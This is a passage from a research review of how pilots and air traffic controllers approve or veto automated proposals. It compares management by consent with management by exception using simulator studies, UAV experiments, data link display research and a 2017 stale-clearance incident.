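| Traffic | Manual | Interactive | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Double | 1.81 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Triple | 28.19 | 4.13 | 3.50 |

The large drop from manual to interactive shows the value of having suggestions, but it doesn't measure the value of being asked. The last two columns are a better comparison for that, and the differences between them are small and point in opposite directions at double and triple traffic. The automated figures also come from only two runs at each level, so 3.50 represents seven violations in total, and Homola left these figures out of his significance tests. The algorithm was also at a disadvantage because it waited until eight minutes before a predicted loss of separation, while the participants could act from 12 minutes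 before.

The results for efficiency followed a similar pattern. At triple traffic, each resolution delayed an aircraft by an average of 81 seconds in the manual condition, 37 in the interactive and 45 in the automated. The difference in delay between manual and interactive could have been due to chance, but the difference in extra distance flown was statistically significant. Each sideways manoeuvre added 11.6 nautical miles in the manual condition and 5.7 in the interactive, while the algorithm by itself added 5.8. At current traffic, the manual condition caused the least delay, partly because some participants gave aircraft shorter routes despite being told not to.

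Suggestions also cut average workload at triple traffic from 5.1 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale. One retired controller gave up during both manual runs at that level. The participants had no radio calls or handovers to handle, and their detection system was always right, so the same traffic would be harder in real operations.

As traffic rose from current levels to triple, participants used the algorithm for 96% of their resolutions, up from 73%, and changed 3% of its suggestions, down from 9%. Yet they rated the suggestions less acceptable, at 5.7 out of seven, down from 6.6. Like the Shannon controllers, they seem to have accepted more because they were busy. At triple traffic they called up about 105 suggestions in half an hour, or one every 17 seconds, and changed about three of them. In those 17 seconds a participant had to pick a traffic conflict, request a solution, judge it and send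 it. At that pace a person adds little to the algorithm's decision, which may be why the interactive and automated runs had such similar results.

Homola deliberately left automation bias and automation failures out of his study, and planted no faulty suggestions. His results are therefore good evidence that people can work productively by consent in heavy traffic, but they don't show how many bad suggestions people would have approved.

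### What pilots knew about the traffic around them

A person must understand the situation to step in after the machine has acted, and people may understand it less well when they are less involved. Dao, Brandt and colleagues (2009) tested this with airline pilots and a version of the same algorithm in *The Impact of Automation Assisted Aircraft Separation on Situation Awareness*. Situation awareness means understanding what is going on and being able to anticipate what will happen next.

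The analysis covered 12 of the 17 pilots because the other five had difficulty learning the tools. Each pilot worked through 48 scenarios of about three minutes, with up to 90 seconds in each to deal with a traffic conflict. In the manual condition, pilots reshaped their route on the display. In the interactive condition, the algorithm proposed a route, which they could change before executing it. In the automated condition, they had to examine the proposed route and then execute it without changes.

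This last condition isn't management by exception either, because the pilots still authorised the manoeuvre. But they couldn't refuse or alter it, so it resembles consent that has become a formality.

After each scenario the pilots answered three questions about the traffic with their displays still in view. They got between 69% and 73% right in all three conditions, but took an average of 27 seconds to answer after the automated condition, compared with 18 after the manual and 20 after the interactive. Dao and colleagues treat speed as a sign of awareness, because a pilot who remembers the answer, or knows where to look for it, will give it sooner. In the nine seconds between the manual and automated averages, an airliner at cruising speed covers about a mile, a fifth of the five miles that controllers must keep between aircraft.

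The automated condition always came first, so the pilots might have been less practised at answering. The researchers compared the first and second halves of that condition and found no improvement. This makes practice a less likely explanation but doesn't exclude it, because the pilots were trained on the route-drawing tool before the other two conditions and may have become more familiar with the display during that training.

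In a follow-up with 80-minute flights, *Conflict Resolution Automation and Pilot Situation Awareness*, Dao, Brandt and colleagues analysed seven pilots under three arrangements, in which the pilots, the controllers or the algorithm were responsible for three-quarters of the traffic conflicts. Pilots answered questions fastest when they were responsible themselves (about 14 seconds) and slowest when the algorithm was (about 17). But the researchers had also switched off the cockpit's conflict detection in the algorithm's condition, so the pilots may have been slower because they had less information, rather than because they were less involved.

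Both experiments suggest that people who help make decisions stay more aware of the situation. That is a reason to expect trouble under management by exception, where the operator may do nothing for long periods and then have to act quickly, but neither experiment put pilots in that position.

### The two arrangements compared by name

The most direct comparisons come from research on uncrewed aircraft, where military planners want one person to control several vehicles at once. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had operators search for targets with simulated aircraft under manual control, management by consent and management by exception. They also varied the quality of the decision aid. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues published a second study in 2004.

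Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) review the two studies together in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*. They report that management by consent worked better than management by exception for operators who controlled up to four vehicles, with the best performance scores and situation awareness ratings and the most trust. In the 2002 study, operators' trust in a less reliable system fell as the number of vehicles grew, but rose when they took an active part in planning and executing decisions.

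In these studies, management by exception gave the operator a fixed time to reject a proposal before the machine carried it out. This is more forgiving than Billings's version, in which the machine has already started, because a fault caught in time needs no repair. Even so, consent did better. But the people and the task were very different from those in an airline cockpit or a control room. A controller who overlooks a traffic conflict may have put two aircraft on a collision course, which is more serious than failing at the job by overlooking a target.

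Management by exception worked better in other experiments with uncrewed aircraft. According to Cummings and colleagues, a 2006 study by Cummings and Mitchell found that it could improve performance when operators scheduled and carried out high-level tasks for several vehicles. Performance under consent could fall dramatically as workload rose. The number of vehicles only partly explains this. In a simulated attack on air defences, operators with little to do performed well whatever kind of decision support they had, but performance was worse among those with a lot to do. Similarly, pilots in Olson and Sarter's survey said they would accept management by exception under high workload.

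Management by exception frees the operator less than one might hope, though. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) modelled how many vehicles one person could handle. A vehicle may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not realised that it needs attention. Including these waits cut the predicted number of vehicles by up to 67%, and loss of situation awareness caused most of the delay. Under management by exception, the queues for a busy operator should largely disappear, but loss of awareness alone still cut the number by 36%, which would reduce a prediction of ten vehicles to about six.

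The worst failure of management by exception that Cummings and colleagues describe happened during the war in Iraq, when the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The system would fire unless its crew vetoed the engagement, and crews had about 15 seconds to do so. Their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they lacked training on a very complicated system.

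Fifteen seconds was plenty for the controllers at Shannon, who could see the aircraft, the proposed turn and the traffic around it. It is therefore hard to judge whether a veto period is long enough without knowing what the operator can find out in that time. Requiring consent might not have saved the two aircraft, because a crew approving each engagement would have been looking at the same misleading display. But it would at least have prevented an engagement when the crew was unsure and did nothing.

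Consent can fail in a similar setting. The review also covers 2006 work by Dunlap and colleagues, who designed a system in which uncrewed combat aircraft proposed plans for the operator to accept, reject or replace. In one experiment, operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and they destroyed more things that were not targets under the higher levels of automation.

### When to step in

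Under management by exception, an operator has to decide when a situation is bad enough to justify intervening. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this decision by asking four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher to imagine a future under free flight, with controllers intervening only when something went wrong.

In the incident the paper describes in detail, two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft lost its radio. It had just reported starting a climb, and its altitude reporting had failed too, so nobody knew its height or where its crew would land. The group worked through the problem together on printed-style radar pictures with no time limit.

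One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft and space them five miles apart. The others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and would waste airspace. They considered asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre in advance, but a busy controller could not listen to them all. They then considered controlling only the aircraft at the front, but someone pointed out that the ones behind would still be manoeuvring as they chose. A general warning was not much use either, because the controllers could not say what the silent aircraft would do. In the end they suggested that the pilots could probably see the aircraft better on their own displays, and let them manage by themselves.

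Dekker and Woods explain this as a double bind. A controller who steps in early doesn't yet know which aircraft will be affected, so has to restrict many of them with little evidence. Waiting provides better evidence, but the controller then has to give detailed instructions to a few aircraft as the situation worsens, and may understand the problem too late to help. They cite a 1976 report that found a similar reluctance to step in at automated steel plants, where supervisors were unsure how their actions would interfere with the automation's own corrections and often let problems grow.

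An alarm does not solve this, because someone has to decide in advance when it should sound. An early alarm will often be unnecessary, but a late one leaves the controller to take over a situation that is already difficult. The controller often needs to know whether the pilots or the machine are handling the problem successfully, which is harder to measure than the distance between two aircraft.

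Experience may not help much either. When a controller intervenes early and nothing bad happens, nobody can tell whether the intervention was necessary. Controllers may therefore gradually wait longer before intervening, until a close call frightens them into stepping in early again.

The study explains the difficulty better than it measures it. Six people discussed imaginary incidents, with no consent condition for comparison, and the aircraft they supervised had human pilots who could make their own decisions. Consent would remove part of the double bind, since the operator would see from a proposal that a decision is due, and nothing would happen until the operator made it. But it would bring back the work that free flight was meant to remove, because a controller would again have to deal with every aircraft individually.

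### What each arrangement costs

Management by consent takes the operator's time for every proposal, including the great majority that are sound. Management by exception takes less time when nothing is wrong, but the operator has to notice a fault unprompted and then undo whatever the machine has done.

Suppose each vehicle makes one proposal a minute and a proper check takes 12 seconds. One operator can then handle five vehicles. Under management by consent, a sixth vehicle would add one unanswered proposal to the queue each minute, so ten would be waiting after ten minutes. Under management by exception, no queue would form, but one action in six would go ahead unchecked. The operator under consent could stop the queue from growing by cutting each check to ten seconds, or clear it with even shorter checks, but this might make all the checks worse. Homola's participants, who handled a suggestion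 every 17 seconds, may have shortened their checks in a similar way.

The earlier comparison of the two arrangements can include the cost of undoing an action. As before, *f* is the share of proposals that are faulty, *m* the share of those that the operator approves under consent, and *s* the share that the operator stops under exception. *L* is the cost of a fault that gets through and *c* the cost of asking. If *R* is the cost of reversing an action that has already begun, consent is worth having when

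*f*[(1 − *m* − *s*)*L* + *sR*] > *c*.

If 1,000 proposals contain ten faults, and the operator would stop six under consent and three under exception, the benefit of consent is 3*L* + 3*R*. When an action is easy to reverse, as when an aircraft has turned a few degrees with plenty of room, *R* is close to zero and 3*R* adds little. When an action can't be reversed, as when a missile has hit its target, the operator can't stop any faults after the machine has acted, so *s* falls to zero. A veto period lets the operator stop some of these faults beforehand, but only if the operator understands the proposal before the time runs out.

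The harm done by asking for consent also depends on what happens while the machine waits. Cummings and colleagues think letting the machine act unless stopped can work well for shutting down a nuclear reactor that is close to a dangerous state, because delay is the main threat and much more serious than an unnecessary shutdown. They consider it dangerous in military command, where the situation is uncertain and the machine's assessment may be wrong.

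The experiments are broadly consistent with this. Management by consent worked better in Ruff and colleagues' studies, where operators had at most four vehicles and had the capacity to take part in the decisions. Management by exception helped when operators had many tasks to schedule and waiting for consent would have caused delays.

In the invented example of two converging aircraft, waiting 15 seconds for a controller's approval makes very little difference when eight minutes are left. When only two minutes are left, the delay is a reason to let the machine turn one of the aircraft at once. But the turn then has to be much sharper, and if it points the aircraft at a third one, the controller has very little time to notice and turn it back.

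## Which changes in design make approval better informed?

Designers can help operators notice a fault in a proposal before they approve it by changing how the proposal looks, how much of it the operator enters by hand, or when the machine gives its advice. Planting faults is again the best way to test whether a change works.

### A route drawn over the weather

In *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, Hahn and Hansman (1992) planted faults in clearances several years before Olson and Sarter did. Nine Boeing 757 and 767 pilots from one airline each flew ten descents in a simulator at MIT, with one researcher acting as the second pilot and another as the controller. Each descent lasted about 20 minutes and included five clearance changes, two of them faulty.

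The clearances came by voice, as text on a separate screen, or as graphics. In the graphic version, the new route flashed on the map display, which also showed the weather radar, and new altitudes and speeds appeared on the altimeter and airspeed indicator. Pilots either typed the clearance into the flight management computer or loaded it with two keystrokes. In some descents they also had to read it back to the controller. The ten descents covered every combination except typing a text or graphic clearance without reading it back.

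One fault in each descent sent the aircraft into bad weather, and the other was usually a routing mistake. For example, the controller told a flight bound for Washington National Airport to expect runway 13, which National did not have but Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, did. In other descents, the controller cleared the flight for an approach to one runway via a point on a different approach. Some clearances led away from the destination, but Hahn and Hansman left these 28 out of their analysis because controllers often send aircraft the wrong way to space out traffic, and one pilot remarked that crews flying into New York "expect anything".

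The pilots detected 80 of the 83 weather faults but only 55% of the 52 remaining routing faults. The display made a difference too.

| Share of faulty clearances | Voice | Text | Graphics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather faults rejected at once | 56% | 52% | 100% |
| Weather and routing faults detected at any stage | 76% | 78% | 91% |

Immediate rejections measure consent better than overall detection does. Hahn and Hansman counted a fault as detected even if the pilot rejected the clearance only after reading it back, programming it or accepting it. With voice and text, pilots eventually caught nearly all the weather faults, but almost half of them only at this later stage. Many probably saw the problem when the new route appeared on the map. With graphics, pilots saw the same picture before they answered. The advantage of graphics in immediate rejections was statistically significant, while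 the difference in overall detection was not.

Graphics helped less when nothing on the map revealed the fault. Pilots with graphics caught every weather fault, so all their misses were routing faults. If routing faults made up the same share of faults in each version, about two in five, these pilots still missed nearly a quarter of them. Hahn and Hansman suggest that routing faults are hard to detect because controllers often have reasons for a change that crews cannot see, whereas a thunderstorm is always unwelcome. A better picture of the route does not show the pilot those reasons.

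The graphic version also spread the clearance over several instruments. Some pilots complained of having to search for its parts and found crossing restrictions and runway changes hard to make out. A pilot checking the invented descent would need one such restriction, the altitude limit at ALPHA. Eight of the nine pilots wanted text and graphics together, which might help, but Hahn and Hansman did not test the combination.

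### Typing a clearance or loading it

The pilots detected 64% of the routing faults when they loaded the clearance automatically and 42% when they typed it in. Hahn and Hansman had expected typing to help, because it makes the pilot go over the clearance again. They concluded that loading the clearance automatically may be better. Typing took much longer, and they thought it used up attention that pilots needed for judging where the clearance would take them.

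The evidence for this is weak. If the faults were spread evenly over the conditions, pilots detected about 20 of 31 faults with loading and nine of 21 with typing, and Hahn and Hansman could not rule out chance. The experiment also put typing at a disadvantage. The simulator's keyboard had an unfamiliar layout, and half the typing conditions used voice, which had the lowest detection rate, while only a third of the loading conditions did. The next clearance arrived after a set interval whether or not the pilot had found the fault, which probably put pilots who were still typing at a further disadvantage.

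Other experiments, however, suggest that pilots notice fewer errors when clearances load automatically. Chandra (1989), in *An Evaluation of Automation for Flight Path Management in Transport Category Aircraft*, studied levels of automation for the same task. According to Hahn and Hansman, her six pilots may have detected fewer of the 60 faulty clearances with automatic loading, but she tested automatic loading only with graphics and without readback, so the cause is unclear. Martin, Dulchinos and colleagues (2013), in *An Investigation of Flight Deck Data Link in the Terminal Area*, cite a thesis by Elizabeth Logsdon as evidence that crews may be less likely to notice faulty parts of a clearance when they autoload it. Olson and Sarter's pilots with autoload knew less about the aircraft's current state and were worse at noticing a clearance for a "descent" to a higher altitude.

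The type of clearance could explain the disagreement. Setting an altitude by hand can prompt a pilot to compare it with the current one. But typing a route means entering a string of names, which reveals little about where those places are or what the weather is like there. Manual entry may therefore draw attention to an altitude fault but distract from a routing fault. None of Hahn and Hansman's faults depended on the aircraft's current altitude.

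Differences in the display are a less likely explanation, since both experiments included text and graphics. Saving time doesn't explain it well either. If that were the main way autoload helped, it should have helped Olson and Sarter's pilots too, because they missed more faults when hurried.

Researchers would need to plant both altitude and routing faults, with and without autoload, to test whether the type of clearance matters. If it does, a designer could let routes load automatically but leave the altitude for the pilot to set. This would add a few seconds to each clearance, and the pilot would still have to notice what the number meant.

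Reading the clearance back also makes a pilot go over it again. In Hahn and Hansman's experiment, readback seemed to help pilots who loaded the clearance and hinder those who typed it, but the experiment included too few faults to establish either effect. Hahn and Hansman suggest the crew could read the clearance aloud in the cockpit, which would use no radio time. Neither method helps much with a fault that sounds normal, because a pilot can repeat a wrong clearance perfectly.

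### Understanding a message and judging it

Later work on data link has mostly measured how quickly and accurately pilots understand messages. Martin and colleagues tested ten Boeing 747-400 crews at NASA's Ames Research Center on simulated arrivals at San Francisco. The crews took an average of 34.2 seconds to answer a data link message and 4.0 seconds to answer a voice clearance. At 250 knots, an aircraft covers about two miles in the extra 30 seconds.

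The crews took longer to answer messages they could autoload than ones they had to enter by hand. Martin and colleagues suggest that the crews may have checked the effects of loading more carefully, or that they needed time to work out which parts of the message would load. The extra time would improve consent only if crews spent it checking, and the response times don't show how they spent it. Pilots rated their workload lower with autoload on two of the three routes.

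Of the 920 messages, 57 led to at least one communication error, such as a pilot stating a speed of 250 knots when the clearance was for 260. Voice clearances produced more of these errors than data link. Long messages caused more errors and questions than short ones, as did instructions that took effect later, such as a speed change at a point ahead. Keeping the words on the screen helps pilots remember them but does not show how a future instruction affects the present plan.

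Graphics make long messages easier to interpret. In *DataComm*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Gallimore, Shingledecker and Tsang (2013) compared text alone with text plus graphics. As clearances became longer, response times rose about 2.7 times as steeply with text alone as with both. Pilots also answered more clearances correctly when they had both. Adding graphics improved performance when a clearance had three or more elements, but helped little with a single altitude change.

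Further experiments in the same project compared text-based and graphic interfaces for answering clearances and composing messages to the controller. Pilots took 34.4 seconds to respond correctly to a clearance with text and 19.9 with graphics. To compose a request, they took 113.7 seconds with text and 43.1 with graphics. Faster requests could make it more practical to refuse a clearance, since a pilot who finds a fault usually has to ask for something else.

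Giving the same message in more than one form does not necessarily help. In *Effects of Data-Link Modality and Display Redundancy on Pilot Performance* (Helleberg and Wickens, 2003), 15 flight instructors flew a light-aircraft simulator and received clearances as text, as synthesised speech or as both. Text gave the most accurate readbacks and interfered least with watching for traffic and holding the flight path. Speech interfered most, partly because pilots looked down to take notes. Adding speech to text did not improve performance and sometimes made it worse, because the sound interrupted what the pilots were doing. Adding graphics to text could still help, since a map, unlike speech that repeats the text, can show how a route relates to the weather.

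Speed matters because people may work around a slow system. In Johnson, Lachter and colleagues' *An Examination of Selected Datacom Options for the Near-Term Implementation*, eight crews negotiated routes around storms with controllers by voice, by data link text messages they had to enter by hand, or by data link messages they could load. Participants with data link often went back to the radio, though the researchers had told them to use it only for safety. Pilots preferred voice, apparently in large part because data link was slow. If a designer adds checks to a slow system, some pilots may bypass them by using something else.

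These experiments don't establish how many faults a clearer message would expose, because a pilot can understand an instruction perfectly and still not notice that it is wrong for the flight. The weather result is stronger evidence because pilots had to reject something, and they did better when the display showed the proposal and the hazard in the same place.

### Showing what the automation will change

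Billings had recommended showing pilots the consequences of a clearance before they consent. Those consequences would have to include anything that will disappear from the stored plan, such as altitude limits that a runway change is about to delete. Neither clearer text nor a map of the route would show these deletions.

In the invented descent, the display could keep the limit at ALPHA on the screen, crossed out, until the pilot accepted or rejected the change. That would give pilots something to notice even if they had no reason to look for the deletion. The graphic clearances in Hahn and Hansman's experiment did this for routes and were very successful with weather, but those pilots already knew that flying into a storm was bad. A pilot who saw a crossed-out limit might assume there was a reason the computer had removed it.

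Missing items lead to errors in real flights too. Shieff (2023), in *CPDLC Gotcha*, reports that the FAA recorded 20 deviations from clearances at Teterboro Airport, near New York, in 2022. Crews had received data link messages that changed part of their route, then failed to reload the departure procedure. Loading the new part correctly did not restore the rest of the plan. A display that pointed out the missing departure procedure would address this, but one that drew only the new part of the route might make the plan look complete.

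A display of changes takes time to read, and a single clearance can alter many items. The display would also miss many goal conflicts, because a computer cannot mark a problem it has no data about. Explaining the machine's reasons is not a proven substitute, since the MAHALO trials did not test whether explanations helped people notice dangerous proposals.

### Advice after the pilot has formed a view

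Smith and colleagues found that an early suggestion can influence a pilot's own assessment. This suggests a different remedy, which is to help pilots form a view before the machine recommends anything. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, came close to testing this with 32 pilots from four German airlines. The pilots flew a simulated Airbus A320 and had to decide which airport to land at instead of their destination.

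All the pilots had a tablet with a map and a table of nearby airports, including their weather, runways, flying times and the fuel that would remain on arrival. The researchers divided the pilots into four groups of eight. The first group had only this information, and saw it only once something had gone wrong. For the second group, the system also ranked the airports at that point and recommended up to three. For the third, it never recommended an airport, but throughout the flight it highlighted possible problems, such as wet runways, and adjusted the highlights to suit the emergency. The fourth group had this continuous support followed by recommendations.

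Zhang and colleagues expected recommendations to encourage backward reasoning, in which a person starts from a proposed answer and looks for reasons to accept or reject it. They hoped continuous support would encourage forward reasoning, from the situation to an answer. The pilots' spoken thoughts and tablet use broadly supported this. In a medical emergency over the sea, for example, pilots with continuous support often used a plan they had already made, while those with only recommendations were more likely to start by checking the system's first choice.

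The test of overreliance began when Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, a plausible alternative and one of the airline's preferred airports. But the system did not take traffic into account, and many other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover. The researchers had told the pilots that the system considered only the information in the table.

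Six of the eight pilots who had only recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic. One of the eight with basic information did so, as did four with continuous support and three with both continuous support and recommendations. The difference between six and one is fairly good evidence that recommendations caused overreliance, and it shows that telling pilots about a system's limits may not be enough to prevent it. It's much less clear that continuous support protected pilots. Even if the support made no difference to those who also received recommendations, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as six and three about 31% of the time.

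Only two pilots in the recommendations group thought of the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside to think for themselves. This is a further hint that the order matters. But pilots who choose to set recommendations aside may be more independent-minded anyway, so this doesn't show that making everyone wait would have the same effect.

The highlights also influenced pilots' choices. The system marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, even though Berlin was a good choice. Pilots said the runways were fine, but many found the red hard to ignore, and some looked for airports without it. A display that highlighted every change to a flight plan could similarly draw attention to harmless changes and make anything unmarked seem safe.

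Some pilots could also have misled themselves by adjusting the system's criteria. When it did not recommend the airport they favoured, they relaxed or removed criteria they considered unimportant. If it then recommended their choice, they took this as confirmation. Changing the criteria is a reasonable way to explore why the system disagrees, but advice that a pilot has adjusted to match his or her own opinion does not independently support that opinion.

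Preparing a view in advance did not slow the final decision. After an engine failure, pilots decided faster than those with basic information by an average of 85 seconds when they had recommendations, 99 seconds when they had continuous support, and 119 seconds when they had both. In the medical emergency, pilots with both decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Many had already chosen Casablanca in case something urgent happened, and the recommendation confirmed their choice.

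Continuous support moves some of the work earlier in the flight, when pilots usually have more time. It still takes their attention, and six of the 32 pilots found so much information at once overwhelming. Preparation also helped only with the problems pilots had prepared for. They had mostly planned for an emergency that required a quick landing, so their plans were of little use when Hamburg closed. None of the four versions showed the traffic at Hanover, so the pilots had to think of it themselves.

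This approach is harder to apply to data link, because a pilot cannot judge a clearance before it arrives. But the system could keep the altitude limits and nearby weather in view beforehand, so that the pilot can check the clearance against them. A controller could work out a solution to a traffic conflict before seeing the software's resolution advisory, if the software predicts the conflict early enough to leave time for both.

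## How well do the simulator results represent real operations?

The experiments show that trained pilots and controllers can approve proposals they should refuse, and suggest some reasons why. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work. Some features of the experiments probably made people look worse than they are on the job, and others probably made them look better.

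### How much thirty pilots can show

Suppose 15 of 30 pilots miss a planted fault. The best estimate of the miss rate is 50%, but the result is also consistent with pilots missing as few as a third or as many as two thirds of such faults (95% confidence interval about 33% to 67%).

Comparisons between displays are less certain. Suppose ten of 15 pilots using text miss the fault, but only five of another 15 using graphics do. If the display made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven. Even if none of 30 pilots misses a fault, the true miss rate could be about 10%.

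These calculations also don't account for the choice of faults. Olson and Sarter tested their pilots on eight. Testing 3,000 pilots on the same eight would give a very precise figure for those faults but reveal little about others. Researchers have good reason to avoid faults that everyone would catch or that nobody could, since neither kind can show a difference between displays. The overall miss rate therefore depends partly on which faults they plant. For example, a different mix of weather and routing faults would have changed Hahn and Hansman's total.

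### Unfamiliar equipment and missing colleagues

Many of the pilots were new to the equipment, such as the keyboard in Hahn and Hansman's simulator. Pilots who are still learning which button to press have less attention for the content of a clearance, so experienced users probably miss faults less often than these pilots did.

Real pilots don't always get much practice either. In *Flight Crew Cooperation during live Controller-Pilot Datalink Communication trials*, Goteman and Dekker describe ten ordinary airline flights that one of them observed from the cockpit while data link was being introduced in northern Europe. The pilots had received written information about the system but no hands-on training before they first used it in flight.

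Practice can also make people less careful. In Aviation Week's *Countering Incorrect Flight Data in Flight, Part 3*, the retired pilot James Albright recalls being tempted to check his first data link climb clearance by radio, but over the years he stopped giving such clearances a second thought. This is only one pilot's recollection, but an experiment lasting a day could not detect such a gradual change.

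Another reason to expect fewer missed faults in service is that an airline pilot has a colleague who might object, whereas in some experiments a researcher sat in the other seat. If each pilot independently misses half the faults, both will miss only a quarter, but that advantage disappears if the second pilot goes along with the first.

Data link makes it easier for the second pilot to simply agree with the first. Both pilots can hear a clearance given by voice, but a text message reaches only the pilot who reads it. On eight of the ten flights that Goteman and Dekker describe, that pilot read the message aloud before answering. The crews had received no new instructions about sharing the work and seem to have developed the habit on their own. The other pilot's reply ranged from a nod to spoken agreement.

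Cardosi and Lennertz (2017), in *Flight Deck Human Factors Issues for National Airspace System (NAS) En Route*, point out that a pilot who has just heard a colleague read a clearance aloud may "read" on the screen what the colleague said and overlook a difference. They recommend that each pilot read the message silently before the two discuss it, though they accept that a busy crew may not always manage this.

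Two pilots who read the same instruction can make the same mistake. In one report published by NASA ASRS (2023), the US system for confidential reports from pilots and others, a crew received a departure clearance that told them to follow the published climb and expect 13,000 feet. Both pilots misread it and set 13,000 feet as their altitude. So a second pilot should reduce missed faults, but probably by less than multiplying the two pilots' miss rates would suggest.

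### Faults that hardly ever happen

Two in five clearance changes in Hahn and Hansman's experiment were faulty, and every one of Olson and Sarter's descents contained a conflict. Nobody has counted all the faulty clearances in real operations, but Airways New Zealand's *Latency Monitor Reject Analysis* (2020) counts one kind. Airbus aircraft can automatically reject a data link message that arrives more than five minutes late. From January 2019 to June 2020, New Zealand's oceanic controllers sent 116,377 messages to Airbus aircraft and received 101 such rejections, one for every 1,152 messages.

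People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in 100 did. If approving clearances works similarly, pilots who meet a fault on every descent will catch a larger share of them than pilots who may go months without one.

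The size of the effect might be quite different in a cockpit. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people recovered most of the rare targets if they could correct their previous answer. Many of the misses apparently came from answering too quickly, and people noticed a moment later. A pilot who must still enter a clearance by hand has time to notice a mistake in the same way, but may not if a single keypress loads the clearance. The chance to correct an answer wouldn't help a pilot who doesn't know that a runway change deletes altitude limits, however common or rare the deletions are.

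The first failure of a reliable aid is also a special case, because the operator has not yet had a reason to doubt the aid. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, had people monitor automation that failed only once in a half-hour session. Among those with other tasks to do, fewer caught the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early. In Olson and Sarter's experiment, a pilot who noticed a fault on the first descent had good reason to look for one on the other seven. An average over all eight descents therefore probably understates how often pilots miss an unexpected fault, and most faults in service are unexpected.

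Being in an experiment has a similar effect. Pilots know that researchers are watching and that a simulator session is likely to include trouble. They are also rested, whereas a crew on a long night flight may be tired.

These influences could easily be as large as the ones that make the simulator results overstate how often pilots miss faults. Pilots in real operations may therefore not miss fewer faults, even though they know their equipment and have a colleague beside them.

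### The refusals that nobody counted

Another weakness is that Olson and Sarter report only how often pilots failed to detect conflicts, so a pilot who refused every clearance would score perfectly. The Shannon experiment had no faulty advisories, so it could not measure missed faults.

The missing figure matters more as faults become rarer. A hypothetical checker catches half of all faulty proposals and wrongly refuses 2% of sound ones. The table shows what this person would do with 10,000 proposals, first with one fault per 1,000 and then with the proportion of faults Hahn and Hansman used. All the figures are illustrative.

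| | 1 in 1,000 faulty | 2 in 5 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty proposals | 10 | 4,000 |
| Faults stopped | 5 | 2,000 |
| Wrong refusals | about 200 | 120 |
| Share of refusals that were right | 2.4% | 94% |

The checker is equally skilled in both columns. In the experiment, almost every refusal would be right, and a 2% rate of wrong refusals would seem negligible. In service, the same rate would mean about 40 wrong refusals for each fault stopped. Colleagues might reasonably complain, and the checker might learn to refuse less often, which would let more faults through. At 12 seconds per check, stopping one fault would also take nearly seven hours of checking.

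That could still be worthwhile if the fault would have put two aircraft on a collision course and each wrong refusal required only a short radio call. But the miss rate alone is not enough to judge whether it is.

### A climb clearance for the previous flight

In September 2017, an airline crew climbed because of an instruction that a controller had meant for an earlier flight. The official account is in the *FANS Problem Report Briefing* (2018) from the Central Reporting Agency, which investigates faults in FANS, a data link system that airliners use over the oceans. The briefing doesn't give the airline or the date. *Iridium fault prompts ban by Oceanic ATC* (Selleck, 2017) gives them as Alaska Airlines and 12 September, and the details are similar enough that the two accounts almost certainly describe the same event.

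The aircraft's satellite equipment had locked up, blocking messages sent through the Iridium network. By the time the crew restarted it, the aircraft was operating a different flight. Many messages then arrived in quick succession, including 11 that were up to six hours old. One was a climb clearance, and the crew complied with it, climbing 1,000 feet according to Selleck. They soon realised that the messages were for the previous flight and radioed the Oakland control centre, which ended the data link connection.

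The US business aviation association, NBAA (2017), says the clearance was nearly 24 hours old. NBAA may have combined two events, because the Central Reporting Agency describes another climb clearance that reached a different aircraft almost 24 hours late. That crew suspected the message was old and did not comply. One crew approved a stale clearance and another refused one, but two cases are far too few to suggest a failure rate.

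Sources also disagree about what the pilots could see. NBAA says that the messages carry time stamps visible to pilots, but IFALPA's *Potential CPDLC Message Delivery Latency* (2017), a bulletin from the international federation of pilots' associations, says that crews had no access to the time of transmission. Cockpit displays vary, so each may be right about some aircraft. If the crew that climbed had no time stamp, their approval was uninformed because of the equipment. If they had one and did not look, their approval resembles automation bias. The wording of the clearance would not have shown them that it was six hours old, since an instruction to climb to a particular altitude reads the same whenever it arrives.

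Several control centres, including Oakland, New York and Auckland, banned data link through Iridium in October 2017. *Iridium Fault Fixed* (Mumford, 2017) reports that they had all lifted the bans by 2 November, after tests of a repair that stopped Iridium from holding data link messages for more than five minutes.

ICAO's *CPDLC Uplink Message Latency Monitor Function* (2018), a bulletin from the UN's civil aviation agency, recommended that North Atlantic control centres start using the latency monitor from 24 May 2018. The controller sends each aircraft a maximum delay, and the aircraft's equipment compares it with the age of every later message. If the equipment marks a message as late, the pilot must ask the controller about it by voice and must not act on it until the controller has replied. New Zealand's controllers began using the monitor on 21 June.

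The bulletin justifies the change by a safety requirement for flying aircraft closer together and doesn't mention the 2017 event. OpsGroup, an information service for flight crews and operators, discusses the change and the event together, and the event may have added some urgency. The Central Reporting Agency had more reason to connect them, since it described the late clearance as a known hazard with "a defined but unused mitigation", the latency monitor.

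The monitor in Airbus equipment rejects late messages without showing them to the pilot. In Boeing equipment, it shows them with a warning and leaves the decision to the pilot, which keeps management by consent but makes the consent better informed. Some aircraft have defective monitors or none, yet their pilots must still accept the controller's message setting the delay, so an acceptance doesn't prove that the aircraft has a working monitor.

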